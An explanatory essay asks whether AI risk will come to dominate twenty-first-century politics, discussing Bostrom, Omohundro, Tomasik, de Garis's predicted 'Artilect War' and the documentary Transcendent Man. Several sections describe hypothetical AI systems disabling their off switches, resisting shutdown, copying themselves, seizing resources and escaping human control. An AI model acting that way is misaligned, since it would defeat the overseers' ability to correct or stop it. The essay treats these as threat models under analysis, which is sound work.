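# Public recognition of AI risk and whether AI will dominate twenty-first-century politics

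## What would it mean for AI risk to be recognized, and for AI to dominate politics?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm, up to human extinction. Most writing on it concerns superintelligence and loss of control. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Parts of the argument that AI poses such a risk go back to the 1960s. In 1989 the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that the question of whether humans or machines should be the leading species would dominate twenty-first-century politics.

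Judging that forecast requires defining its terms, because people can hear of a danger without believing in it, believe in it without voting on it, and vote on it for a year or two without building parties or alliances around it.

### The arguments, and why they are hard to believe

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik traces the idea of machines turning on their makers to *Frankenstein* (1818) and guesses that most people in Western countries have at least heard of it. Films and novels mostly leave out the reasoning for why this might happen, which doesn't require the machine to be hateful or conscious.

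Part of that reasoning is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) holds that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom or kindness. A machine could excel at all three and have the single aim of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating the digits of pi forever. The thesis leaves open how likely any particular goal is. Bostrom also allows exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

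People resist the thesis because the only highly intelligent beings they have met are human. Bostrom borrows an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and didn't consider whether a giant insect would. People make a similar mistake when they assume that a clever enough machine would get bored with counting grains of sand. A more respectable version of this assumption is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that even if such truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand them.

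Another philosopher, Thorstad (2026), tried the question on a real system in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumors to speed up the research. The model answered no, with sensible moral reasons. That is decent evidence against the crude worry that machines will follow instructions to absurd lengths because they don't understand what people meant. It is weaker evidence about orthogonality, which concerns what a system pursues, and a good answer in a chat window is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do with real power.

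The argument that even a sand-counting machine might be dangerous is called instrumental convergence: some intermediate aims help with almost any final aim, so systems with very different goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom's list of these includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter and acquiring resources. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* includes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot told to fetch a cup of coffee disables its own off switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

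Giving an AI a modest goal doesn't obviously make it safer. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use extra resources to check its count, and then to check the check, as long as checking had no downside for it and no other action looked better. Humans could get in its way, and they are made of matter that it could put to other uses.

The argument doesn't assume that machines have a survival instinct, so the reasonable objection that they have no instincts doesn't refute it. Bostrom compares the behavior to filing tax returns, which people do to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. Nobody would say they have a drive to file. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), whose early papers Bostrom credits, argued in *AGI-08 Talk*, a 2008 lecture, that a chess robot can't play when it is off, so a capable one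 would act to prevent its shutdown. It would copy itself onto other machines and take resources for the same reason. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports being surprised by the reaction. His nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, but adults at his lectures stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others accused him of treating machines as if they were people, a mistake he thought he was avoiding.

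Many specialists are barely familiar with the argument either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Just over half nonetheless agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and about a third agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough. Field suspects that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, in which case the wider profession is probably less familiar with the argument than the respondents were.

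Thorstad knows the argument well and still thinks it proves too little. He points out that money is useful for many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe must show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, not just that power would be useful to them, and Thorstad finds no good argument for that. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes an intermediate view. He finds at least some truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little, since one often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. That exception makes his view less reassuring,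 because such a chance would be most likely to arise with superintelligence.

Whether any system gets that chance depends partly on speed. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion."

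Some of the people building AI now make a version of the argument themselves. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, wrote GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) with OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and others. Only thousands of researchers now work on the most advanced AI. Companies can run many copies of an AI system at once, so automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, which would help to build better successors. Years of progress might fit into months. The paper cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The figure is self-reported and far from full automation, but it is a steep rise.

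Observers disagree about whether a loop has begun. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, some see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see something closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets. The September paper concedes that limits on hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow the process or prevent it, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on the American outlet Axios. Tomasik thinks a gradual transition is more likely. He cites the argument that an AI improving itself into a world power would have to outpace the entire world economy, and might do better to specialize and sell its services like everyone else.

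Daily experience also teaches people to expect gradual change. A popular 2015 account of AI on the blog Wait But Why compares the situation with 1988, when computer scientists could say that the internet would become important and other people would look at their own computers and doubt it. AI may be even harder for outsiders to judge. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, reports that 17 of 25 participants expected companies and governments increasingly to reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If so, ordinary people may never see the evidence most likely to persuade them.

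Wait But Why ties the arguments together in a story. A small company builds Turry, a machine whose goal is to write and test as many handwritten notes as it can and to keep improving. It becomes better at improving itself. The engineers break their own rules by connecting it to the internet for an hour, and a month later everyone on Earth is dead and the machine is turning the planet into sheets of paper that read "We love our customers." Turry never comes to hate anyone. The blog overstates its case when it says that nobody warning about AI has an evil machine in mind. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the reasoning of speakers on AI risk, and among the pessimists it records four lines of argument about a hostile uprising like the one in *The Terminator*, compared with five about alien minds that need not be conscious.

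### From hearing of a risk to voting on it

Awareness means having heard of a risk or an argument, whether or not one accepts it. By that standard AI risk has been widely known for decades, but it matters what people have heard. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* is aware of killer robots but may never have heard the argument that a machine told to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Fiction can also make the risk harder to take seriously. Wait But Why cites the author James Barrat, who compares a warning about AI to a Centers for Disease Control announcement about vampires.

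Concern means saying, when asked, that one is worried. It takes more than awareness, since a person may know an argument and think it wrong, or think it right but the danger too distant to worry about. A respondent can report being worried about twenty things in one questionnaire without giving up anything for any of them. Salience is how much importance people give an issue relative to others, above all when they vote and have to weigh their worries against each other.

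People can be aware of a risk and concerned about it without giving it much weight in politics, as nuclear war shows. A voter may know roughly what a hydrogen bomb would do to her city and tell a pollster that it worries her a great deal. When the pollster asks her to name the country's most important problem, she says rent, and in November she picks a candidate without knowing what either of them thinks about nuclear weapons. She is aware and concerned, but the issue has almost no salience for her. Her views are consistent, because the danger has been there all her life, nothing on the ballot seems likely to change it, and rent is a more immediate problem.

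Nuclear weapons have shaped alliances, treaties and military budgets since 1945. Tomasik thought that AI might similarly become something "that everyone is afraid of but that countries can't stop."

### Four tests of dominance

An issue dominates politics when it stays near the top of public priorities for years and shapes what parties or states fight over. Four tests help determine whether an issue meets this definition.

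The most direct test is whether AI gains a lasting place among the top answers to most-important-problem questions, in which pollsters ask people to name the biggest problem the country faces. People usually answer in their own words, so the pollster hasn't suggested the issue to them. A brief jump after a frightening incident wouldn't be enough.

Next, parties or coalitions have to sort by the issue, so that knowing which side a person is on politically tells you much about their view of it. AI risk may be poorly suited to this because avoiding extinction is a valence issue, one on which nearly everyone wants the same outcome and parties compete over who can deliver it. Parties divide more readily over position issues, on which people want opposite outcomes. De Garis's question of whether to build machines that surpass us at all could become a position issue if enough people wanted such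 machines and enough others wanted to forbid them.

A third test is whether the issue is central to relations between states, so that they threaten each other over it, bargain about it and form alliances around it.

The last condition is persistence over decades. A forecast about a century can't come true in one election cycle, and many issues that fill the news for two years have disappeared from it after ten.

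An issue that meets all four tests dominates politics on any reading, but an issue can also meet some and fail others. The voter with the rent to pay, for example, may never mention a weapon to pollsters even if her country arranges its foreign policy around it. AI could likewise matter enormously between governments and very little in elections. "AI dominates politics" would then be true in one sense and false in another, and it would be better to say which sense is true than to average the two.

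### Which AI issue?

Evidence that AI is a political issue is often mistaken for evidence of a narrower claim, that loss of control to AI is a political issue. A town can fight a data center over electricity bills, a union can bargain over automation, and parents can demand that chatbots be kept away from their children, all without having an opinion about superintelligence. The September 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion likewise lists AI-enabled pandemics, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and large-scale labor disruption separately from the risk that superintelligent systems irreversibly escape human control. Specialists disagree about which of these dangers deserves the attention. When Field's 2025 survey asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one respondent answered that people rule it out as impossible, and another answered that the pressing danger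 is corporations using AI unethically.

Each of the four tests therefore has to be applied twice, once to AI in general and once to loss of control. A survey respondent who names "AI" as the country's biggest problem may be thinking of layoffs. Narrower concerns could still lead to measures that affect the risk of losing control. For example, the paper calls for auditors inside the leading AI companies, and a legislature might require them because of cyberattacks or fraud, even if none of its members had thought about an intelligence explosion. But de Garis's forecast was about whether humans should remain the leading species. If elections were fought bitterly for a century over AI's effects on jobs and electricity prices, AI would be at the center of politics, but that question would barely have been addressed.

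## Who predicted that AI would dominate the century's politics, and why?

Hugo de Garis went back to university at 40 to take a doctorate in artificial intelligence, and later spent eight years in Japan working on what he hoped would be the world's first artificial brain. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, published before he moved there, de Garis (1989) expected computers to have as many artificial neurons as a human brain within one generation, and researchers to know how to use them in brainlike ways within two. He thought twenty-first-century world politics would then probably center on who or what was to be the dominant species on the planet, and he called for a world conference on the question. The article was a cover story in AI Magazine, but its subject was a long way from the profession's daily work. The contents page of that issue, *Vol. 10 No. 2* (1989), also lists a piece on the limits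 of expert systems, which are programs that follow rules taken from human specialists, and a column about a prize for a chess computer.

De Garis worked out the politics over the next two decades. He wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay addressed to philosophers, in May 1989. "Artilect" is his contraction of "artificial intellect" and means a machine of godlike intelligence. His book *The Artilect War* existed in draft by 2001 and came out in 2005. An eleven-page conference paper with the same title summarized the case in 2008. "Species dominance" is his name for the question of whether humanity should build machines that would surpass it.

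### The argument

De Garis started his argument with hardware, predicting that a single atom would store one bit of information by about 2020. He based this on Moore's law, the trend since the 1960s of engineers doubling the number of transistors on a chip every year or two. He also expected molecule-sized robots to let neuroscientists see how the brain uses its circuits, and engineers to copy what the neuroscientists found.

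De Garis claims only that nobody could rule out the resulting machines turning on people. His 1990 essay describes a machine that experiments on its own structure and keeps the changes it judges to be improvements. It judges them by a standard at the top of its design, so if it alters that standard too, it has nothing higher by which to judge the change. De Garis thinks survival might then be the only test left, as in biology. The machine could lose whatever sympathy for humans its builders had put in, and if it were short of materials, it might decide to get rid of the hungriest of the inferior species. He dismisses Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that stop robots from harming people, because a machine that changes itself at random could lose them.

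The argument from random self-modification differs from instrumental convergence and is in one respect weaker. Bostrom's list of useful intermediate aims includes keeping one's present goals, so a capable machine would have a reason not to risk changing them at random. But in the draft of *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) also makes a more modest point that doesn't depend on random self-modification. He built circuits by mutating them and selecting the best, and he could learn how the result behaved only by watching it. Developers of today's leading systems use training methods that he didn't foresee, but they can't work out a system's behavior from its internal structure either.

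In 1989, de Garis thought that governments would fail to ban potentially dangerous AI because it would arrive in 20 to 50 years, before there was a world state able to enforce a ban. Each military power would fear that the other side was building smarter soldier robots. By 2001 he had named the powers as the United States and China and added a commercial motive: household robots, teaching machines and artificial companions would sell so well that the world economy would come to depend on them. The draft's glossary defines "creeping Cosmism" as the process by which every institution wants its computers to be a little smarter to solve some particular problem, without anyone ever deciding to build a godlike machine.

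People would then have to take sides. The Cosmists, named after "cosmos", want to build artilects and see this as humanity's destiny, or even as a religion compatible with science. They accept the risk that the machines might exterminate humanity. The Terrans, named after "terra" (earth), find that risk unacceptable and conclude that nobody should be allowed to build artilects anywhere, even in deep space, because the machines could come back. The Cyborgs hope to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

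Some of de Garis's readers thought conflict could be avoided if everyone became a Cyborg, because no one would be left to object. He called this naive, since people would convert at different speeds or refuse. In his example, a mother adds a computer the size of a grain of sugar to her baby's brain. Almost all of the child's thinking would then happen in the computer, and a Terran would think she had killed her baby and replaced it with something alien. In 2001 he treated Cyborgs as a subgroup of the Cosmists. By 2008 he had given them a camp of their own, though he still expected Terrans to see no difference.

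De Garis belonged to both main camps, writing in the draft "So publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist." In 2008 he was directing a project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved modules while warning that the descendants of such machines could lead to the deaths of billions. According to the Wikipedia article *Hugo de Garis*, the religious studies professor Robert Geraci reads *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalyptic scenario. That description fits the Cosmists well, since de Garis writes of gods, awe and destiny, but we can't tell whether people will fight over an idea just because it comes from religious feeling.

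He compares the new division to the one over who should own capital, which split the world into capitalists and communists and produced the Cold War. He expects species dominance to replace capital ownership as the question that defines political camps. This is a strong claim, because the ownership of capital shaped domestic politics in many countries, and alliances between them, for generations. A successor would therefore have to pass all four tests of a dominant issue.

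### The order of events

De Garis set out the steps in 2008:

1. Molecular tools transform neuroscience, and artificial brains become the world's largest industry.
2. The products get smarter every year, and the debate spreads from technical specialists to the general public.
3. As the gap between robots and people narrows, political parties form around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions.
4. Alarm grows into panic. Assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies, and saboteurs attack robot factories.
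5. Terrans seize the world government that de Garis thinks likely to exist by mid-century, and begin to exterminate Cosmists and Cyborgs.
6. The Cosmists, who have seen this coming and armed themselves, strike back, and the war kills billions.

The Terrans strike first because humans would have no chance against artilects or advanced Cyborgs once they exist, whereas the Cosmists are still human and can lose a war. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, so they prepare, which gives the Terrans more reason to hurry.

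The 2001 draft reaches the same end by a longer route. Intellectuals and "techno-visionaries" raise the subject, journalists keep covering it between technical advances, and politicians avoid it as science fiction until they see that it has become popular. Then there are one or more serious incidents. Perhaps a household robot poisons its owners, smart weapons escape control, or machines throw the stock market into chaos and millions of people lose their jobs. The United Nations then tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Some countries hold out because their economies depend on the industry, but eventually every country adopts Terran policies, and the Cosmists retreat to an asteroid, disguised as a mining company. De Garis says that he is only speculating by this point, and asks readers to invent better scenarios.

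The world government in the fifth step weakens the rest of the argument, which relies on rivalry between states to prevent a ban. A single government would have no military rival and could impose one. De Garis's best answer is that individuals might be able to build artilects in a basement, so enforcing even a universal ban would require a police state. That may be true, but the conflict would then be police work against a hidden minority, which looks less like the Cold War than he suggests.

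### From fast machines to intelligent ones

De Garis supports his claim about godlike machines by comparing their processing speed with the brain's. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each connected to roughly 10^4 others, and each connection signals at most about 10 times a second, for a total of 10^16 bits per second. A handheld device that stored a bit on every atom and switched each one in a quadrillionth of a second would process about 10^40 bits per second, and one the size of an asteroid 10^52. The handheld device would be 10^24 (a trillion trillion) times as fast as the brain, and the asteroid-sized one 10^36 times as fast.

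These are ratios of processing speed. De Garis says the section containing them "proves" that artilects will have mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above ours, but he concedes that the best supercomputers of 2008 came close to the brain's speed and were "far from being intelligent by human standards". If equal speed didn't produce equal intelligence, there is no reason to expect a trillion times the speed to produce a trillion times the intelligence. He also says "We still haven't a clue how the brain works" in *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website.

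Others also relied on hardware trends. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, expected half a century of growing computer power to take robots from the level of reptiles to that of mammals, then primates, then people. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity*, based his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years on the steady improvement of hardware, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also repeated a critic's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for 30 years.

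No computer stored one bit per atom by 2020, and neuroscience still has no complete account of how brains produce intelligence. AI advanced anyway, because engineers found that large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data could do many things without anyone first working out how the brain does them. De Garis, Moravec and Vinge were right that hardware would matter a great deal, but de Garis was wrong to expect that limited knowledge of the brain would hold AI back.

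That error affects his political forecast, because he was counting on the obstacle to provide time. A reader had pointed out that if machines went from interesting to superhuman very quickly, people would have no chance to form factions, and de Garis said that no other reader's question had made him think so hard. He called the interval between the first signs of machine intelligence and its explosive growth the "climbing time", and accepted that if it lasted less than about five years there would be no artilect debate or artilect war. There might still be a war between humans and machines, which humans would lose. He thought the public would need five to ten years to react, and he expected the climb to start no earlier than 2030 and to take at least ten years, probably much longer, because scientists would have to decipher the brain piece by piece. Engineers who don't need to decipher the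 brain might build powerful machines sooner than he expected, which could leave less time for factions to form and make his political forecast less likely to come true.

### The curve of war deaths and the lecture-hall votes

De Garis takes his figure of billions of dead from a graph. It shows 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, followed by the artilect war. Deaths rose fifty- to a hundredfold between 1815 and 1945, and the same growth over another 130 years would give 2.5 to 10 billion by 2075, which is consistent with his figure.

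Three wars are weak evidence for a trend, and much of this one depends on which wars were chosen. The mid-nineteenth-century Taiping Rebellion in China killed about 20 million people. With that war on the graph, deaths don't rise between the 1860s and 1918. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. De Garis is also careless with related totals. In 2001 he put political deaths in the twentieth century at about 200 million, and in 2008 at about 300 million.

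Even if the curve were sound, it would only indicate how deadly a major war might be. De Garis says that any major war late this century would typically kill billions, whatever its cause, so he needs another reason to think people would go to war over AI.

At the end of his lectures, de Garis asked people to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that the machines might decide to wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the votes split around 50/50, sometimes 60/40 one way or the other. He concluded from the even split that the issue would become bitterly divisive.

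De Garis doesn't give the dates, the number of voters or the number of lectures. People who choose to attend a talk about godlike machines differ from the public, and these people voted just after hearing the case from a man who wanted to build them. The vote also had no consequences for them, so it can't show whether any of them would put the question ahead of taxes or schools in an election. De Garis doesn't rely on the vote consistently. Elsewhere in the draft he predicts that most people will side with the Terrans because fear is powerful, and he writes of the "vast Terran majority" that might drive the Cosmists off the planet.

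He also reports that most people he met were, like him, torn between the Cosmist and Terran positions. A country where everyone is torn would produce the same 50/50 vote as one polarized into two hostile camps, but it might compromise or put off the decision, whereas the polarized country might fight.

### High stakes and political attention

De Garis's prediction rests mainly on the inference that an issue with such high stakes will dominate politics. When a correspondent asked whether problems such as nuclear weapons and the mass extinction of species were more pressing, he asked in reply what could matter more to human beings than the survival of their species. He thought those other problems would take second place by mid-century. He reasons about violence in the same way. Past wars concerned the survival of countries, but he expects a war over AI to concern the survival of everyone and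 therefore to arouse proportionally stronger passions.

But people don't give issues attention in proportion to their stakes. Nuclear war threatened billions throughout de Garis's adult life, and he still expected a different question to define the century. He knew about this problem, and the draft explains well how the public might stay calm. People adapt, "the very constancy of the threat will soften its impact", and they keep buying useful machines as long as no one gets hurt. In his scenario, the calm ends when machines in people's homes visibly approach human ability and an incident then frightens everyone. This argument is better than the one from stakes, and more testable, because he specifies what would have to happen before politics changed.

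De Garis also answers the objection that avoiding extinction is a valence issue. His Cosmists understand the risk to the species and would accept it, because they don't put survival first. The most fanatical of them hold that one artilect is worth a trillion trillion human beings. If many people came to think like that, species dominance would clearly be a position issue, since people would disagree about whether human survival should come first.

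The letters de Garis prints in the draft suggest that few of his own readers did. One reader tells him to put a bomb in every machine so that humans remain the masters. Others would build respect for humanity into the software, or keep the machines away from weapons, or expect humans and artilects to merge gradually. One takes the Terran side and would destroy any machine that recognized itself in a mirror. None of them says that creating a god would justify human extinction. Those who favor building the machines mostly think that the danger is small or that engineers can manage it, and de Garis tells them they are naive.

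His correspondents, like his audiences, weren't a representative sample, but their disagreement looks more familiar than the one he forecast. People can argue for decades about how large a risk is and whether the proposed safeguards would work. These arguments can become bitter and partisan, as arguments about pollution have, without half of humanity accepting its own replacement. They would also leave open a compromise that de Garis's scheme rules out, in which governments allow the machines but regulate them.

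### Tomasik's more modest forecast

Tomasik, writing mostly in May 2014, started from the opposite observation, that the idea of machines with their own priorities had been in public view for decades and most people, including many in the elite, ignored it. He attributes this partly to the world being large and full of other problems, and to AI seeming far off. He also blames science fiction. Mentioning Hollywood was often enough to end a conversation about AI, and he admits he would have reacted the same way until late 2005, when he found a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and assumed the author was crazy. The next year he began to follow the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with advanced AI. He took its ideas more seriously than Kurzweil's but was embarrassed to mention it, because the word "Singularity" made listeners suspect insanity.

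He didn't expect the neglect to last. Awareness might grow gradually as AI improved, or an "AI Sputnik moment" might cause a sudden surge of interest, as the Soviet satellite did for space in 1957. Either way, he thought governments and the public would debate AI policy heavily in the coming decades. He quotes Stuart Russell, who expects control and safety to become central to AI, just as containing the reaction is central to nuclear fusion research. Russell's comparison suggests a future that de Garis doesn't consider, in which engineers handle much of the problem as part of their ordinary work and voters hear little about it.

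Tomasik predicts much less than de Garis does. He expects heavy debate over policy, but AI could be heavily debated and still be only one of twenty contested subjects, and he predicts no parties, camps or wars. He compares AI with nuclear weapons in that an arms race might stop countries from giving up something that everyone fears. De Garis also expected this rivalry to defeat a ban, but thought that the fear would then lead to a mass movement and finally to violence. If AI follows Tomasik's comparison, people might fear it for decades and live with it. He also points out that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and didn't destroy the Soviet Union. He doubts that this settles what the only country with superintelligence would do, since AI would allow far more surveillance and control. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that whoever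 holds a temporary advantage and fears losing it will strike first.

Both men misjudged how soon people would pay attention. De Garis expected a vigorous debate among intellectuals well before 2010 and thought the issues in his book would be well known within a decade, but in 2014 Tomasik could still ask why most people ignored them. In February 2015, Tomasik added a note to his essay saying that after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and many others had spoken about AI risk, and almost every major news outlet had run at least an article or two. He wrote that this had happened "far sooner than I imagined it would."

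An article or two per outlet is evidence of awareness, but it doesn't show that readers believed what they read, let alone that they would vote on it. De Garis badly wanted this kind of publicity and had hoped to get it with a Hollywood film, but he didn't think it would be enough without better machines. He wrote in 2001 that the public can hear a warning only so many times before it gets bored and replies, "Yeah yeah, we've heard that."

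## What did the documentary on Ray Kurzweil and later films tell their audiences?

De Garis had hoped for a Hollywood film, but in 2009 he appeared instead in *Transcendent Man*, Barry Ptolemy's documentary about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose optimism de Garis considers naive. The film competed at the Tribeca festival in New York that April and went on sale in early 2011. It brought de Garis's forecast to a new audience, although he was only one of the speakers in a film about Kurzweil's hopes.

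### A film about not dying

Ptolemy read Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and thought it one of the most profound ever written. Scientific American's *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, a review from the time of the film's release, reports that he followed Kurzweil across five continents for two years, with Kurzweil's cooperation. In the book, Kurzweil predicts a "singularity" around the middle of the century, when artificial and enhanced intelligences will take control of technical progress and transform human life. Reason's *Briefly Noted* gives his date as 2045.

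Kurzweil expects computers to match human intelligence in 2029 and people to merge with them afterwards, with tiny machines in their blood and brains. He extrapolates his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress keeps speeding up. On screen he explains that thirty ordinary steps take you to 30, while thirty doublings take you to about a billion.

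Most of the film is about death. It opens with Kurzweil in silhouette, describing how lonely dying must be. He then says cheerfully that he goes back to thinking about how he isn't going to die. His father, a composer, died of heart disease at 58. Kurzweil has had diabetes, undergoes heart surgery during the film and takes about 200 pills a day, hoping to last until medicine can keep him alive indefinitely. He stores his father's letters, music and bills because he believes a future AI could combine them with DNA and family memories to produce a replica of him. The film presents superintelligence mainly as the technology that will make all this possible.

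### Who warns of what

Brooke Yu captioned a screening for a university class that Dan Berleant taught in April 2013. The resulting *Transcript* (2015) seems to cover the whole film. The captions are rough and rarely identify who is speaking, but reviews and the cast list make most speakers recognizable.

De Garis introduces himself as a professor hired to build China's first artificial brain. He points out that people kill mosquitoes without a thought because they consider them inferior, and asks how anyone could be sure that artilects wouldn't see humans the same way. He predicts a war between those who would build the machines and those who would forbid them, with billions of dead. He says he would risk human extinction to build an artilect. The film also includes his forecast that the issue will dominate global politics and color the century. That line appears in the captions just before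 his introduction and closely matches the abstract of his 2008 paper.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks the optimists and the pessimists both claim to know more than anyone can. He thinks Kurzweil's happy outcome is possible, and so is a terrible one. He finds it outrageous to suppose that people can control everything, since he can't imagine a bacterium mastering him. In his view, a machine ten thousand times smarter than we are might work out how to reprogram our brains, or might join up with aliens. He doesn't conclude that people should leave AI alone, because biotechnology and nanotechnology carry their own risks.

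Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, defines the singularity more bluntly as the point where humans lose control. He expects something like *The Terminator*, with machines giving humans orders. His solution is to become part machine. Surgeons put an array of 100 electrodes into the nerves of his left arm, and he exchanged signals over a network from New York with a robotic hand in England.

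William Hurlbut, a physician at Stanford, also warns of tragedy, but his concern is biological. He thinks evolution has tested the human body for so long that exaggerating one feature will cause harm elsewhere. He adds that, as a Christian, he believes people overcome death spiritually. Chuck Missler, a Christian radio host, expects Armageddon to come before Kurzweil's machines. Neither man is warning about AI risk, although a viewer could easily come away with a general impression that critics predict disaster.

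The film's most direct statement of the technical problem seems to come from Kurzweil. The speaker in the captions says that engineers can look for technical defenses against a virus, but that AI has no such fix, because intelligence is the most powerful phenomenon there is. He says the challenge of the century is to keep AI reflecting human ideals. This is close to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. But he drops the subject almost at once, saying that "they" will really be "us". If humans merge with the machines, he sees no separate party whose aims could go wrong. De Garis had called the idea of merging naive when his readers proposed it.

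### The argument that is missing

Viewers of *Transcendent Man* learn that machines may surpass people soon and that nobody can promise the machines will care about us. They hear much less about why the machines would harm us.

Nobody in the captions describes a machine that causes a catastrophe because its makers gave it the wrong goal. Neither the orthogonality thesis nor instrumental convergence appears, so viewers never hear the idea that a machine with a mundane, harmless aim might still have reason to stop people from switching it off. Good's intelligence explosion appears only in outline. Kurzweil describes a civilization speeding up as its tools improve, and one speaker mentions machine intelligence improving repeatedly until it takes control, but nobody explains how a machine might do this by designing its own successor.

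The mosquito comparison makes the important point that a machine could kill people without hating them, but it doesn't explain why one would. People swat mosquitoes because mosquitoes bite, and a viewer might reasonably think that a superintelligence would have no similar reason to kill us. Bostrom offers a reason when he argues that humans could get in the way of almost any goal and are made of useful matter.

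The film covers a war between humans over AI more fully than machine indifference. De Garis explains what each side wants and estimates how many people would die, but he poses his worry about the machines as a question that he says nobody can answer. A careful viewer could conclude that the main danger is other people fighting about AI.

Few viewers seem to have listened that carefully. In the discussion after the class screening, one student called Kurzweil crazy, as Tomasik had assumed when he found a Kurzweil book in 2005. Another wondered whether the same had once been said of people who claimed the Earth goes around the Sun. The class talked about Kurzweil's father, his diabetes and whether his pills contained vitamin B12, and nobody mentioned the war. But one student said he had never before thought that something much more intelligent might look at us the way we look at flies or mosquitoes.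 By his own account, then, the film introduced him to part of the case for AI risk, though he was only one student in a class whose instructor had assigned it.

The venture capitalist David Cowan, whom Kurzweil's son had invited to a screening, praised the film in MIT Technology Review but misdescribed de Garis and his war. He wrote of a "Frenchman" rambling about a world war over robotic rights. De Garis is Australian, and his war is about whether to build the machines at all. Cowan thought the critics looked saner than Kurzweil at first, but less so as the film went on.

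The film's publicity added another confusion by tying the danger to machine consciousness. According to the blurb on Apple TV's sales page for *Transcendent Man*, critics fear that people may be unable to control machines once the machines achieve consciousness. The blogger at Dead End Follies (2011) likewise wrote of self-aware AI and technology that might turn on us, "like a bad dystopian scenario". Someone who learned of the danger this way, and who doubts that a computer could ever be conscious, would have good reason to dismiss this version of it, but not the stronger arguments for AI risk, which don't require consciousness.

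### What the reviewers objected to

Several reviewers complained that Ptolemy was too fond of his subject. In *Film review*, written for the trade paper Variety, Barker (2009) called the documentary insightful but "transparently on his side", and expected it to increase Kurzweil's visibility and speaking fees. Scientific American's reviewer called it "too starstruck and reverent", and objected that although critics appear in the film, none is shown arguing directly with Kurzweil, so viewers can't tell who has the better case. This matters for AI risk because de Garis calls Kurzweil naive, and Kurzweil never has to answer him face to face.

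The magazine's reviewer listed questions the film left unanswered, mostly about biology. The reviewer wanted the film to challenge Kurzweil's claim that evolution speeds up exponentially as technology does, his faith in supplements, his description of genes as software and, above all, his plan to recreate his father. The reviewer also watched Kurzweil take questions after the New York screening. When someone asked what he had got wrong, Kurzweil said he had reviewed his predictions and found about 86% of them correct. The reviewer had also checked them and disagreed.

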